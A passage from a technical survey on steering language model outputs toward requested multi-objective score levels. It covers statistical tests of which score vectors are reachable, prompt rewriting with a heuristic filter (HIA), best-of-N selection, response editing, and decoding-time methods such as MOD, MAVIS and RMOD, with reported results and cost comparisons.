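Scorer errors have the opposite effect and can make an impossible goal look reachable. If the scorers wrongly report a match for 0.5% of responses, a sample of 779 will contain about four false matches. A second scorer should check every response that adds a new vector to the set.

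The guarantee holds only for the chosen starting contexts, inputs and scorers, and Cheng and colleagues say that results do not carry over if any of these changes. For example, an instruction outside the pool of inputs might reach a vector that was not reached in the test.

Extending the test to a controllable set means repeating it for k randomly chosen starting contexts and keeping only the vectors that occur for all of them. The required number is

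k ≥ log(ε × δ_C) / log(1 − α)

where ε limits how much the estimate may wrongly include, and δ_C is the risk of exceeding that limit. The reasoning is similar to that for m. A vector that the model can reach from fewer than 90% of contexts has a chance of less than 0.9ᵏ of surviving all k tests. With α = 0.1 and both other values at 0.05, k is 57.

The error risks of the separate tests add up, so each prompt also needs a smaller δ than a single test would. For three objectives with p = 0.008, keeping overall confidence at 95% requires about 100,000 responses.

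### The cost of more objectives and levels

The number of bins is the number of levels raised to the power of the number of objectives. The table gives the number of responses needed for one prompt, with five levels per objective and δ = 0.05. The last column uses p = 1/N, the largest value of p at which the test could cover every score vector.

| Objectives | Score vectors (N) | Responses at p = 0.01 | Responses at p = 1/N |
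|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 459 | 21 |
| 2 | 25 | 619 | 153 |
| 3 | 125 | 779 | 975 |
| 4 | 625 | 939 | 5,892 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,125 | 34,504 |

If p stays at 0.01 as the number of vectors N grows, the number of responses needed rises slowly, but the guarantee covers a shrinking share of the vectors. With p = 1/N, the number of responses grows slightly faster than N. Finer scales also increase N. Three objectives with 11 levels each give 1,331 vectors, which need about 13,600 responses at p = 1/N.

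Cheng and colleagues note that related attributes leave fewer combinations to cover, which helps a little. They also recommend coarser bins, such as safe and unsafe. A user with only one goal needs even fewer responses, because there is only one bin to find. The formula then reduces to log(δ) / log(1 − p), which gives 299 responses for p = 0.01. The evaluator can also aim every input at that goal.

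Testing each objective separately can't replace the joint test, though it would take less work. A model that can write at complexity 4 and can write at verbosity 0 may not be able to do both at once. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked models to turn structured data into text with humour levels from 0 to 4. For an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, the rank correlation between requested and judged humour was 0.73, but it fell to 0.31 when the prompt also requested a fixed level of persuasiveness.

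### Formality in small models

Cheng and colleagues applied the full test to the small models SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Each conversation began with an opening line from another model. The user then asked for a story with a formality between 0% and 100%, and a trained scorer rated the result. If the score was off, the next message told the model whether the text was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. The researchers allowed five turns and set α = 0.1, with a tolerance of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

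With no examples in the prompt, none of the three models became controllable over the whole range, and all tended to produce formal text. With five examples, at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% formality, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The researchers had checked by hand that some input could produce each end of the scale, so impossible requests cannot explain the failures there.

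The examples may have made the task easier than it looks. In the dialogues that Cheng and colleagues examined, Qwen3-4B usually took the example closest to the requested score and changed a few words. This is a legitimate way to reach a score, but it may not work for a long answer to a real question.

Even after receiving the size and direction of their last error, the models did not settle on the target, and many responses overshot it. In one dialogue, the requested formality was 96.31%, and Qwen3-4B's first response scored 99.72%. Its later responses were short commands to proceed to a location "at once", "immediately" and "without delay", all scoring above 99.6%, and the fifth response was identical to the second. With a tolerance of 0.1, all five count as reaching the target, although the corrections barely changed the score. In another dialogue, where the requested formality was 25.65%,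 a single correction moved it from 12.27% to 25.24%.

The loop built by Zhou and colleagues discarded edits that moved the text away from the target, a safeguard these dialogues lacked. This may explain part of the difference in results, though the models and tasks also differed.

Larger models did better, but not by enough to make them accurate. Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters without giving them examples. The 14B model's average error was about 0.25. Random scores would give an average error of 1/3, but a model that ignored the request and always wrote text with a formality of 0.5 would do about as well as the 14B model. The correlation between the requested and resulting scores shows that the larger models did respond to the request.

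### Tasks with better control

The same small models did much better when asked for a string of 1 to 10 characters. Given five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B produced strings of exactly the requested length most of the time. Gemma3-4B had the best result of the three models, but its controllable set contained only 80% of the lengths. A few starting contexts can prevent a model from reaching certain lengths even when its calibration is almost perfect on average.

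Success on one simple task did not predict success on another. Qwen3-4B perfectly controlled whether it produced an odd or even number, but Gemma3-4B did not. When asked for a sentence with a given average word length, Gemma3-4B controlled 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B 7%. Qwen3-4B often produced stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox.

More recent models can also miss simple numerical targets. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Claude Opus 4.8 complied 82% of the time, and GPT-5.5, with reasoning turned off, complied 63% of the time. These rates measure compliance on a single attempt and don't estimate the reachable set, but they are high enough to show that most of the targets were reachable.

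The wording of the request had a large effect on compliance. In a second run, Claude Opus 4.8 complied 80.7% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" and 24.0% of the time with "Use no word count except N". An evaluator who tried only the second wording would greatly underestimate what the model can do, which is a practical reason to include varied wordings in the pool of inputs.

Meeting many requirements at once is still harder than meeting a few. In the benchmark *LIFT* (2026), Claude Fable 5's score on the short tasks dropped from 0.92 with few constraints to 0.81 with many, while GPT-5.6 Sol's dropped only from 0.95 to 0.92.

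### What to do with an unreachable request

If the system can't find a response with the requested scores, it should first tell the user, because returning the closest response without comment would hide the failure. A useful report also includes how many responses the system tried, which steering methods it used, and the closest score vector it found, so that the user can decide whether that compromise is acceptable.

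A second option is to relax the tolerance. Zhan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced an exact word count 58% of the time but stayed within a range of 8 to 12 words every time. Zhou and colleagues also loosened their definition of difficulty. Scores from four readability formulas seldom fall in the same narrow band, so they required only the average score to fall within it. They also made the band for the hardest level six grades wide. Passages at that level averaged 1.6 to 2.1 grades above the centre, so many would have fallen outside a band two grades wide.

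The third option is to change the means of steering, which can change the reachable set. Adding five examples made two of the small models controllable on formality. Longer instructions may also help. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) derived a limit on what prompts can achieve in a single attention layer, the part of a model in which tokens exchange information. According to *When control meets large language models* (2026), that limit loosens in proportion to the number of tokens in the added instruction. Because the result applies to only one layer, it can't be used to work out how long a prompt must be to reach a particular score.

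One can also steer the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that this almost always puts the model in a state that no prompt could produce. But different internal states can lead to the same text, so prompts may still be able to reach the same scores.

Prompting sometimes achieves higher scores than steering a model's activations. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some targets were broad, such as an enthusiastic tone, and others required an exact word, such as "hooray". On Gemma-2-9B, three ways of steering activations scored between 1.67 and 2.94 out of 4 on the broad targets. On the exact ones, two of them scored below 0.1 and the third scored 1.72, while prompting scored around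 3 on both kinds of target. A request that fails with one method is therefore worth testing with another, on a new sample, before concluding that it is impossible.

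## Steering by rewriting prompts and selecting responses

Someone using a commercial model through its API can rewrite the prompt and choose among the model's responses. Both methods can steer the output toward requested scores without access to the model's parameters.

### Writing the levels into the prompt

The simplest method is to state the goal in the prompt, for example "complexity 1, verbosity 3 and coherence 4, each on a scale from 0 to 4", and describe the levels. The model needs to generate only one response.

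Models tend to follow numeric scores in a prompt in the right direction, but too weakly. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put instructions such as "formality: 2/7" before 100 writing prompts for Qwen3-8B, varying the number from 1 to 7. GPT-5-mini then rated each response on the same scale. On average, the rating rose by 0.32 per requested step, or only about 1.9 levels from 1 to 7. The judge agreed only moderately with human raters (kappa 0.41), but its ratings rose by 0.61 per step for a method that acts during generation, so it could detect larger differences.

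*SENSESHIFT* (2026) describes a similar compression in GPT-4o-mini, an older model. The researchers asked it for positive, neutral and negative story endings, with and without the word "very". Adding "very" barely changed the measured sentiment, the endings drifted toward the positive, and few scores came near either extreme.

When a model's output score changes less than the requested score, a developer can partly correct for this by asking for more than the user wants. Suppose a request for 4 out of 7 produces a 4, and the slope is 0.32, so each extra point requested adds 0.32 points to the output. A request for 6 then produces about 4.6. The correction is limited because even a request for 7, the maximum, produces only about 5.

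Models are better at getting the order of scores right. Labroo and colleagues prompted models to write persuasive arguments with qualities such as humour at a requested level from 0 to 4. The rank correlation between requested and judged humour was 0.95 for Gemma 3-12B and 0.92 for Qwen3-14B. When the prompt also requested a random level of persuasiveness, the correlations fell to 0.83 and 0.88. Clarity was harder to control, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.65 even when it was the only request, perhaps because the models rarely write unclearly. Adding a random level of politeness cut Gemma's correlation for clarity to 0.12 but left Qwen's almost unchanged at 0.63.

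Examples may help more than feedback. In the formality tests by Cheng and colleagues, five examples in the first message let Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reach a wider range of scores than five turns of feedback without examples did. The opposite was true of SmolLM3-3B.

All of these models are small or old, and current frontier models may follow requested levels more closely. Claude Opus 4.8 usually met exact word counts in tests by Zhan and colleagues, but unlike a word count, "complexity 1" means little without the rating guidelines. The prompt should therefore include those guidelines and, if possible, a sample response for each level.

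### Drawing several responses

If one response misses the goal, the system can draw more and keep the closest. This is best-of-N, with closeness to G taking the place of the highest score. If each draw matches the goal with probability q and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one match in K draws is

1 − (1 − q)^K

For three objectives with five levels each, a response that ignores the request matches a goal chosen uniformly at random 0.8% of the time. Putting q = 0.008 into the formula gives a 12% chance of at least one match in K = 16 draws and a 64% chance in K = 128. Reaching 95% would take 373 draws.

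Real draws from one prompt do worse, because 0.8% is an average over goals. For a particular prompt, the model may match some goals often and others never. The correct average, which *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives for repeated attempts at problems of varying difficulty, is

1 − E[(1 − p)^K]

where p is the chance of a match for one particular prompt and goal, and E is the average over all of them. The table shows how much this matters. In every row, a single draw matches 0.8% of goals.

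| Scores of the model's responses | K = 1 | K = 16 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all 125 score vectors | 0.8% | 12.1% | 64.2% |
| Spread evenly over 10 score vectors | 0.8% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Always the same score vector | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

If only ten score vectors are possible, no number of draws can match more than 10 of the 125 goals. Smaller differences between prompts also slow progress. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) studied repeated attempts at solving mathematics problems and breaking models' safeguards. For each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this chance over all problems shrinks more slowly, as a power law, because the hardest problems have a tiny chance of success on each attempt.

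Studies disagree about how much one model's responses vary. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves across samples. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared 23 models in 13 languages, using a similarity score that equals 1 for texts with the same meaning. The average score was 0.857 between responses from the same model, 0.750 between responses from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the 2025 study used too low a baseline, because it compared answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts, which naturally have little in common.

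For steering, similarity in scores matters more than similarity in meaning. Two explanations of how to register a company can contain the same facts but differ by two levels of verbosity. A developer can check how much scores vary by scoring a few dozen responses to one prompt and counting the distinct score vectors. If there are only a few, changing the prompt or the model is likely to help more than sampling more responses.

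Selection has another limit, since it can only return what the model already produces. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a bound on how far best-of-N moves the distribution of responses. Measured by KL divergence, the shift is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

or 3.86 for 128 draws. Turning an outcome with a probability of 0.8% into a certainty would take a shift of log 125, or 4.83. No similar formula limits a change of prompt, because one added line can transform the response and a long addition can leave it almost unchanged.

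Drawing responses one at a time and stopping at the first match saves calls. If each response has a 0.3 probability of matching, a system with a limit of 16 draws needs 3.3 on average. A second scorer should still check the selected response.

### Filtering prompts before answering them

Rewriting the prompt can make the wanted scores more likely, but no one knows in advance which rewrite will work. Answering every candidate is expensive if the response model is large. Nakamura and colleagues therefore predict the scores before generating any response. Their method, HIA (heuristic-guided inference-time alignment), handles a request in six steps:

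1. The user supplies a prompt and a goal vector.
2. A language model called the prompt optimizer receives both, along with descriptions of the objectives, and writes N versions of the prompt.
3. Small models called heuristic reward models predict the scores that each version would earn. Their only inputs are the rewritten prompt and an identifier for the response model.
4. A filter keeps the K versions whose predicted scores are closest to the goal.
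5. The response model answers those K prompts.
6. The full scorers, which read the actual responses, score the answers, and the system returns the closest one.

The researchers trained the heuristic reward models much as they trained the full scorers, but with the identifier in place of the response. They used about 100,000 samples per objective for complexity, verbosity and coherence, and about 200,000 for the political objectives. The response model needs no training, but switching to a new one requires new samples.

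The prompt optimizer must keep the user's intent, leave questions as questions and not mention the requested levels. Its instructions contain one worked example, which may mislead it. In it, the user asks how to start a company, with a verbosity of 5 and a "right" score of 1. The researchers' verbosity scale stops at 4, and a "right" score of 1 is close to apolitical, yet the rewritten prompt asks for examples of companies that align with right-wing ideology. An optimizer that copies this pattern would treat a low score for a quality as a request for that quality.

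The example may also leak into unrelated requests. In one case from Nakamura and colleagues, the owner of a medical spa asks for instructions for a treatment device and wants a coherence score of 4. One of the five best rewrites asks for the steps "to set up the company", which the user never asked for. A filter that compares only predicted scores cannot detect when a rewrite has changed the question.

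It is also unclear which prompt the full scorers receive with each response, because the paper's formula uses the rewritten prompt but its pseudocode passes the original. The choice affects the verbosity score, since raters judge verbosity relative to what the prompt requires. A long answer may seem excessive for the user's short question but appropriate for a rewrite that asks for extensive detail. Using the original prompt is better because the user will read the answer as a reply to it.

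### How far scores follow from the prompt

The filter works only if the scores of responses can be predicted from the prompt. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, tested this for general quality. They drew 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from five models and averaged the scores from a reward model. A linear model given only the prompt explained 46% to 59% of the variation in these averages on new prompts, depending on which model wrote the responses. Within single categories the figure was mostly lower, for example 23% to 27% for prompts that test instruction following.

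HIA's filter has a harder task in that it compares versions of the same question and must predict scores for a single response instead of an average of 32, but the rewrites often help by asking openly for more detail or simpler words. *IPR* (2025), trained on over 1.5 million examples, also predicts scores from a prompt and the identity of a model, to choose which model should answer.

A filter for goal vectors should predict the probability of each score level and rank prompts by how likely their responses are to match G. Predicting the average score is not enough for a request in the middle of the scale, because a prompt can average the requested score without ever producing it.

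### Searching in several rounds

The basic version writes all its candidates at once. Greedy search works in rounds so that the prompt optimizer can learn from earlier attempts. In each round, the optimizer writes 32 prompts, the filter keeps up to four, and the response model answers them. The system then adds the best prompt and its measured scores to a history, which the optimizer receives in the next round. Over four rounds, the search generates 128 prompts and up to 16 responses.

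Beam search follows two lines of attempts for two rounds, while greedy search follows one line for four, with the same total number of calls. Beam search is less likely to get stuck on a poor early choice, but greedy search gives the optimizer more rounds of feedback.

### Results with one response

Nakamura and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct both to optimize prompts and to generate responses. They set N = 128 and chose the objectives and goals at random. They planned three sets of 100 prompts for each combination of method and number of objectives. For comparison, they replaced the filter with a random choice among the rewrites.

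The table gives their results for K = 1 on complexity, verbosity and coherence. Each cell has values for one, two and three objectives. The last two rows are the calculated baselines for responses that ignore the goal.

| Method | Goal completion (%) | Max error | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 21.67, 4.00, 0.33 | 1.43, 2.04, 2.57 | 1.43, 2.30, 3.10 |
| Rewrites, random choice | 24.00, 4.50, 0.67 | 1.31, 1.95, 2.48 | 1.31, 2.18, 2.95 |
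| Rewrites, filter | 31.00, 6.33, 2.33 | 1.24, 1.87, 2.44 | 1.24, 2.08, 2.88 |
| Beam search, random choice | 25.33, 4.33, 1.33 | 1.29, 1.90, 2.46 | 1.29, 2.14, 2.94 |
| Beam search, filter | 30.00, 6.33, 1.00 | 1.13, 1.90, 2.40 | 1.13, 2.09, 2.84 |
| Greedy search, random choice | 26.67, 7.67, 1.50 | 1.27, 1.89, 2.41 | 1.27, 2.12, 2.89 |
| Greedy search, filter | 30.00, 8.33, 1.67 | 1.15, 1.85, 2.37 | 1.15, 2.06, 2.82 |
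| Always 2 | 20, 4, 0.8 | 1.20, 1.60, 1.78 | 1.20, 1.87, 2.36 |
| Always (2, 2, 4) | 20, 4, 0.8 | 1.47, 2.08, 2.45 | 1.47, 2.34, 2.98 |

The two rows for plain rewriting give the clearest comparison, because Nakamura and colleagues do not explain how a search with several rounds fits a budget of one response. With one objective, the filter raised goal completion from 24% to 31%, a gain of 7 percentage points. The 29% improvement they report is the relative gain.

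The 31% probably comes from fewer trials than planned. The paper reports a standard deviation of 3.00 between sets of prompts. If the researchers calculated it as they did for their other entries, no whole numbers of matches in three sets of 100 give both 31% and 3.00, but 28 and 34 matches in two sets do. With 62 matches in 200 trials, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 25% to 38%, which excludes the 20% expected by chance. The gain over random choice is less certain, with an interval from −1 to 15 points if the two tests are treated as independent.

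The filter raised completion in eight of nine comparisons and lowered L2 distance in all nine, which covered three search methods, each with three different numbers of objectives. This consistency makes a real effect more plausible, but the comparisons are not independent because they share prompts and heuristic reward models.

The original prompt's errors are close to those of a response that always scores (2, 2, 4), as expected from a model that writes clear text of moderate length and difficulty. Compared with that default, greedy search with the filter cut the max error from 1.47 to 1.15 for one objective, but only from 2.45 to 2.37 for three. No method beat the "always 2" baseline on either distance with two or three objectives. Some of the improvement could therefore come from more moderate responses, which a test with shuffled goals would reveal.

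On the political objectives, the filter had no consistent effect on completion, raising it in four of nine comparisons and lowering it in four. With one objective, the filter lowered completion from 25.00% to 21.00% in beam search and from 24.33% to 21.00% in greedy search, but raised it from 17.00% to 20.67% in plain rewriting. Differences of this size are within sampling error, and the chance rate was 16.7%. With three objectives, no method exceeded 1% completion.

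The filter reduced the max error in eight of the nine political comparisons, so its choices often came closer to the requested scores without matching them. But the best results were only slightly better than a constant score of 2 on this six-level scale for one and two objectives, and worse for three. Their max errors were 1.45, 1.99 and 2.50, compared with 1.50, 2.03 and 2.29 for the constant score. The results may be weak because the political scorers learned from pairs, so their zero point can shift between prompts. Hasanaliyev and colleagues point out that such scores need not be predictable from the prompt alone, even in principle.

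### Why the filter stops helping

When Nakamura and colleagues allowed more responses, the filter's advantage shrank. As K approached 16, random choice began to do better than the filter. This happened on both sets of objectives and was clearest for plain rewriting. They suggest this is because the heuristic reward models make errors and randomly chosen prompts are more varied.

Randomly chosen rewrites can beat filtered ones when several responses are drawn, because they are more varied. Suppose that responses to filtered rewrites match the goal 60% of the time for half of all requests and never for the other half, where the heuristic models are wrong. Responses to randomly chosen rewrites match 25% of the time for every request. With one response per request, filtering succeeds on 30% of requests and random choice on 25%. With four, at least one response matches on 49% of requests with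 filtering and 68% with random choice. Extra responses don't help filtering where the heuristic models are wrong, because the prompts it selects share the same mistake.

A system with a larger budget could fill half of its places with filtered prompts and the rest with randomly chosen ones. It could also limit how many near-identical rewrites pass the filter. Either change would need testing with a separate final scorer.

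The best prompt also depends on how many responses the system will draw. In *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), from the same group, choose the prompt and the number of responses together. Their algorithm tests combinations on sample queries and discards the worse half in each round. To save calls, it reuses a batch of 32 responses as several smaller batches. Across six tasks, it did up to 50% better than optimising the prompt alone and up to 25% better than choosing the prompt first and then the number of responses. The gains from additional responses shrank sharply beyond 16.

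### Editing the response

The alternative to changing the prompt is to let the response model answer normally and then revise the answer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaAligner*, trained a separate model for this. Their training data consists of pairs of responses to the same question, with a record of which response is better on each objective. MetaAligner learns in three stages:

1. It copies responses unchanged, so that it starts from a habit of preserving the text.
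2. It turns one response into another that is equally good on the named objectives.
3. It turns the weaker response into the stronger one, given the names and descriptions of the objectives on which the stronger one wins.

At inference time, the response model writes an answer and MetaAligner edits it, so a request takes one call to each model. The editor needs only the text of the answer, and the same editor can work with many response models.

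Yang and colleagues tested it on ten models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4 compared each response with a reference answer from the dataset. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with four quality objectives, a 1.1-billion-parameter editor raised the average win rate of Llama-2-Chat-70B by 13 percentage points, and a 13-billion-parameter editor raised it by 37. The gains tended to shrink for larger response models, and the smallest editor made Claude 3 Sonnet slightly worse on harmlessness. These results provide little evidence about whether a small editor could improve a current frontier model.

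Users can add an objective by describing it. The 7-billion-parameter editor raised the win rate on readability by 17.5 points without having been trained on that objective. But users can only ask for a response that is "better" or "equal", so they cannot request a specific score, such as a complexity of 1.

The same approach could target specific score levels if the training instruction included the scores of the target response. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 contain several rated responses to each prompt, and any two responses to the same prompt would give an example of moving from one score vector to another. This would combine MetaAligner's editing with the relabelling idea from robotics.

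The readability loop by Zhou and colleagues already edits text toward a target level without a trained editor. Its advantage over rewriting the prompt is that each correction starts from a known error in an existing text. However, the loop measures that error with a reliable formula, and a complexity scorer would be less reliable.

### Finding one prompt for many requests

HIA searches again for every request, whereas most prompt-search methods search once and reuse the result for all inputs of the same kind. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits*, search a fixed set of prompts using a limited number of test calls. In one version, they look for the prompt with the highest average score on a primary objective among those that meet a threshold on another. After each round of tests, the algorithm ranks the prompts that appear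 to meet the threshold by the primary score, places the others below them and drops the lowest. On two summarisation datasets, it achieved over 80% and 90% of the best possible result, while simpler methods achieved 20% to 50%.

Another version looks for all the prompts on the Pareto front. *MO-CAPO* (2026) does the same and also takes cost into account. Both return a set of prompts with different trade-offs between average scores, and neither aims at a goal vector.

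A developer could adapt the idea to recurring goals by storing one tested instruction for each goal vector. Mahmud and colleagues found good combinations for 27 settings of weights and budget with as few as 5,000 test responses. A search of that size adds an average of half a response per request over 10,000 requests.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a misleading instruction in a stored prompt can affect a whole class of later answers, while a bad rewrite for one request affects only that answer. But people can read a stored prompt, compare it with earlier versions and restore one if needed.

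### Choosing by cost

The table lists the calls for one request with three objectives and separate scorers. The scorers and heuristic reward models in HIA have about 400 million parameters each, so Nakamura and colleagues treat their compute as negligible.

| Method | Calls to the response model | Other calls | Most suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels in the prompt | 1 | None | A first attempt costs little, or the user can tolerate a small miss |
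| Best-of-N with K draws | K | 3K scores | Responses vary and matches are not too rare |
| HIA with plain rewriting | K | 128 rewrites, 384 predictions, 3K scores | The response model is expensive and K is 1 or 2 |
| HIA with greedy search | Up to 16 | 128 rewrites, 384 predictions, up to 48 scores | Feedback helps and the user can wait for four rounds |
| MetaAligner | 1 | 1 edit | The user wants more of a quality, not a set level |
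| Stored prompt | 1 | None after the search | The same goals recur |

Whether HIA saves money depends on the price of a rewrite. If a rewrite costs a fraction c of a response, 128 rewrites and one response cost as much as

1 + 128c

plain responses. At a hundredth of the price, HIA competes with the best of two plain draws. At a tenth, it competes with the best of about 14.

In the main experiments, the same 70-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts, of up to 256 tokens, and the responses, of up to 512. At those limits, c would be 0.5, and one filtered response would take as much compute as 65 plain ones. Nakamura and colleagues intend the method for settings where the prompt optimizer is small or runs locally, so the savings depend on whether an optimizer that uses much less compute can write equally useful prompts. Testing the filter with such an optimizer against plain draws, at the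 same total compute, would show a developer whether it is worth adopting.

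## Steering during generation: token probabilities and hidden states

Developers who run the response model themselves can steer it while it generates a response. They can change the probabilities used to sample each token, or edit the hidden states, which are the lists of numbers the model computes for each token and uses to produce those probabilities. This is hard because scorers rate finished responses, so these methods need to predict the final scores after only a few words.

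### The best policy for a weighted sum

Most methods that act on token probabilities start from the same problem as RLHF, which is to raise a reward R without moving far from a reference model, here the unsteered response model. If π(y) is the probability of a complete response y, the best policy maximises

E[R(y)] − η × KL(π, π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π, and η sets how heavily it counts. To find the best policy, define

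π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/η) / Z

where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for R(y) and substituting the result turns the quantity to maximise into

η × log Z − η × KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only if π = π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each response's original probability by exp(R/η) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

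Now let R be a weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ, with weights that add up to 1. Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *MAVIS*, show that the solution splits into one factor per objective:

π*(y) ∝ [π_ref(y) × exp(R₁(y)/η)]^w₁ × … × [π_ref(y) × exp(Rₙ(y)/η)]^wₙ

∝ π₁(y)^w₁ × … × πₙ(y)^wₙ

Here πᵢ is the best policy for objective i alone, and ∝ means equal after rescaling. With one policy per objective, a developer could in theory handle any weighting of the objectives without more training.

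### Applying the product one token at a time

The formula covers whole responses, and no program can evaluate every possible response. Multi-objective decoding (MOD; Shi et al., 2024) instead applies the same product to next-token probabilities.

Suppose only two tokens, A and B, are possible. One policy gives them probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) and the other (0.3, 0.7). With equal weights, the products are

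√(0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.490 and √(0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.374

Dividing each by their sum gives about (0.57, 0.43). An ordinary average gives (0.55, 0.45), which is nearly the same. The two rules differ more when one policy gives a token almost no probability. If the policies give token A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, the average is 0.45 but the rescaled product is 0.09.

Working token by token is an approximation because it ignores what comes next. The exact probability of a token a is

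P(a) ∝ π₁(a)^w₁ × π₂(a)^w₂ × C(a)

where C(a) is the sum of the weighted products over all possible continuations after a. It equals 1 if the policies agree on what follows and falls as they disagree. Suppose they agree after A, but after B one policy gives the next two options (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). Then C(B) is √0.09 + √0.09 = 0.6, and the exact probabilities are about (0.69, 0.31) instead of (0.57, 0.43). MOD gives too much probability to tokens that lead to a conflict later.

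The table compares MOD with five related methods. They differ in how they evaluate a candidate token and in who or what sets the weights.

| Method | How it judges a candidate | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| MOD | Probabilities from one fine-tuned model per objective | The user |
| MAVIS | Final scores predicted by one small model per objective | The user |
| PARM | Token rewards from a single model that takes the weights as input | The user |
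| RMOD | Predicted final scores for blocks of tokens | A calculation for each block that favours the worst-served objective |
| SITAlign | Average scores of sampled continuations | A calculation for each token, based on the user's thresholds |
| CAGE, the common-agency game | Token rewards, reduced by a game between the objectives | The user |

### Predicting where a token leads

MOD requires a fine-tuned copy of the response model for every objective. Carleton and colleagues replace these copies with value models, which predict the final score of a response from its beginning. For each new token, their method works as follows:

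1. The response model lists its most probable next tokens.
2. Each value model predicts the final score on its objective if the response continues with a given candidate.
3. The program multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(β × weighted sum of predictions), where β = 1/η.
4. It rescales the results and draws a token.

For example, if two candidates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and weighted predictions of 1.0 and 1.5, setting β = 2 raises the second candidate's probability from 0.4 to 0.64.

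With perfect value models, this would produce the same token probabilities as MOD with perfect policies, including the same error about later conflicts. The advantage is that the value models are smaller. They start from TinyLlama, which has about 1.1 billion parameters, while the response models in the main tests have 7 or 13 billion.

A value model trained on unsteered responses predicts the score a response would get if steering stopped after the next token. It therefore undervalues tokens whose good continuations are rare without steering. To correct this, Carleton and colleagues train the value model in rounds. They generate several continuations from random points in each response, average their scores and fit the value model to those averages. They then use the new value model to steer the next round of responses. For Llama-2 7B, this took two to four rounds, depending on the objective.

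MAVIS achieved better trade-offs between helpfulness, harmlessness and humour than MOD. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, Qwen 2.5 72B, acting as judge, chose MAVIS over MOD in 56.5% of comparisons for the 7B response model and 59.5% for the 13B one. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, with the two responses shown to the judge in both orders. The standard error is at least 3.5 points, so the 7B result is barely distinguishable from an even split.

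PARM, by Lin and colleagues (2025), needs only one reward model for all objectives because the model takes the user's weights as an input. Adding an objective requires retraining the reward model, whereas MAVIS needs only one more value model. When Carleton and colleagues put all the weight on one objective, MAVIS's reward was 36% higher than PARM's for helpfulness and 22% higher for harmlessness, though these percentages depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. With equal weights, the judge preferred MAVIS in only 52% of comparisons.

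It is also unclear how much PARM gains from using a single model. Carleton and colleagues describe it as consistently better than its predecessor GenARM, which uses a separate reward model for each objective. But in tests by Chen and colleagues, who developed CAGE, GenARM had a slightly larger hypervolume than PARM (110.66 against 102.64).

### Letting the weights change during the response

In RMOD, the weights depend on which objective is doing worst. The response model proposes several blocks of tokens, 16 blocks of 16 tokens in the main tests, and value models predict each block's final score on every objective. Let Vᵢ(z) be the prediction for objective i after block z. The program then looks for the weights that minimise

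log E[exp(λ × (w₁V₁(z) + … + wₙVₙ(z)))]

where E averages over the proposed blocks and λ controls how far the weights may concentrate on one objective. It selects the block with the highest weighted prediction under these weights.

Suppose block A has predicted scores of (3, 0) and block B has (1, 1). Equal weights select A, which averages 1.5 against B's 1. The formula puts all the weight on the second objective, because any weight on the first would raise A's value. It therefore selects B. If a block is as long as a whole response, the method becomes a form of best-of-N.

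Son and colleagues scored responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, then measured how often the lower of a response's two scores exceeded the lower score of the unsteered response. With GPT-4o as judge, this happened 59.1% of the time for RMOD and 57.6% for equal weights, a difference that sampling error could account for with about 1,000 test prompts. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for equal weights and 0.32 for ordinary generation, so nearly all the extra time goes into proposing and scoring blocks rather than finding the weights.

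SITAlign recalculates its weights for every token to meet the user's thresholds. The program takes ten candidate tokens and samples continuations to estimate each one's final score Qᵢ on every objective. It multiplies a candidate's probability by

exp((Q₁ + λ₂Q₂ + … + λₙQₙ) / β)

where Q₁ belongs to the primary objective, and β plays the role of η. A multiplier λᵢ is zero if the expected score already exceeds its threshold and positive if the threshold would otherwise fail.

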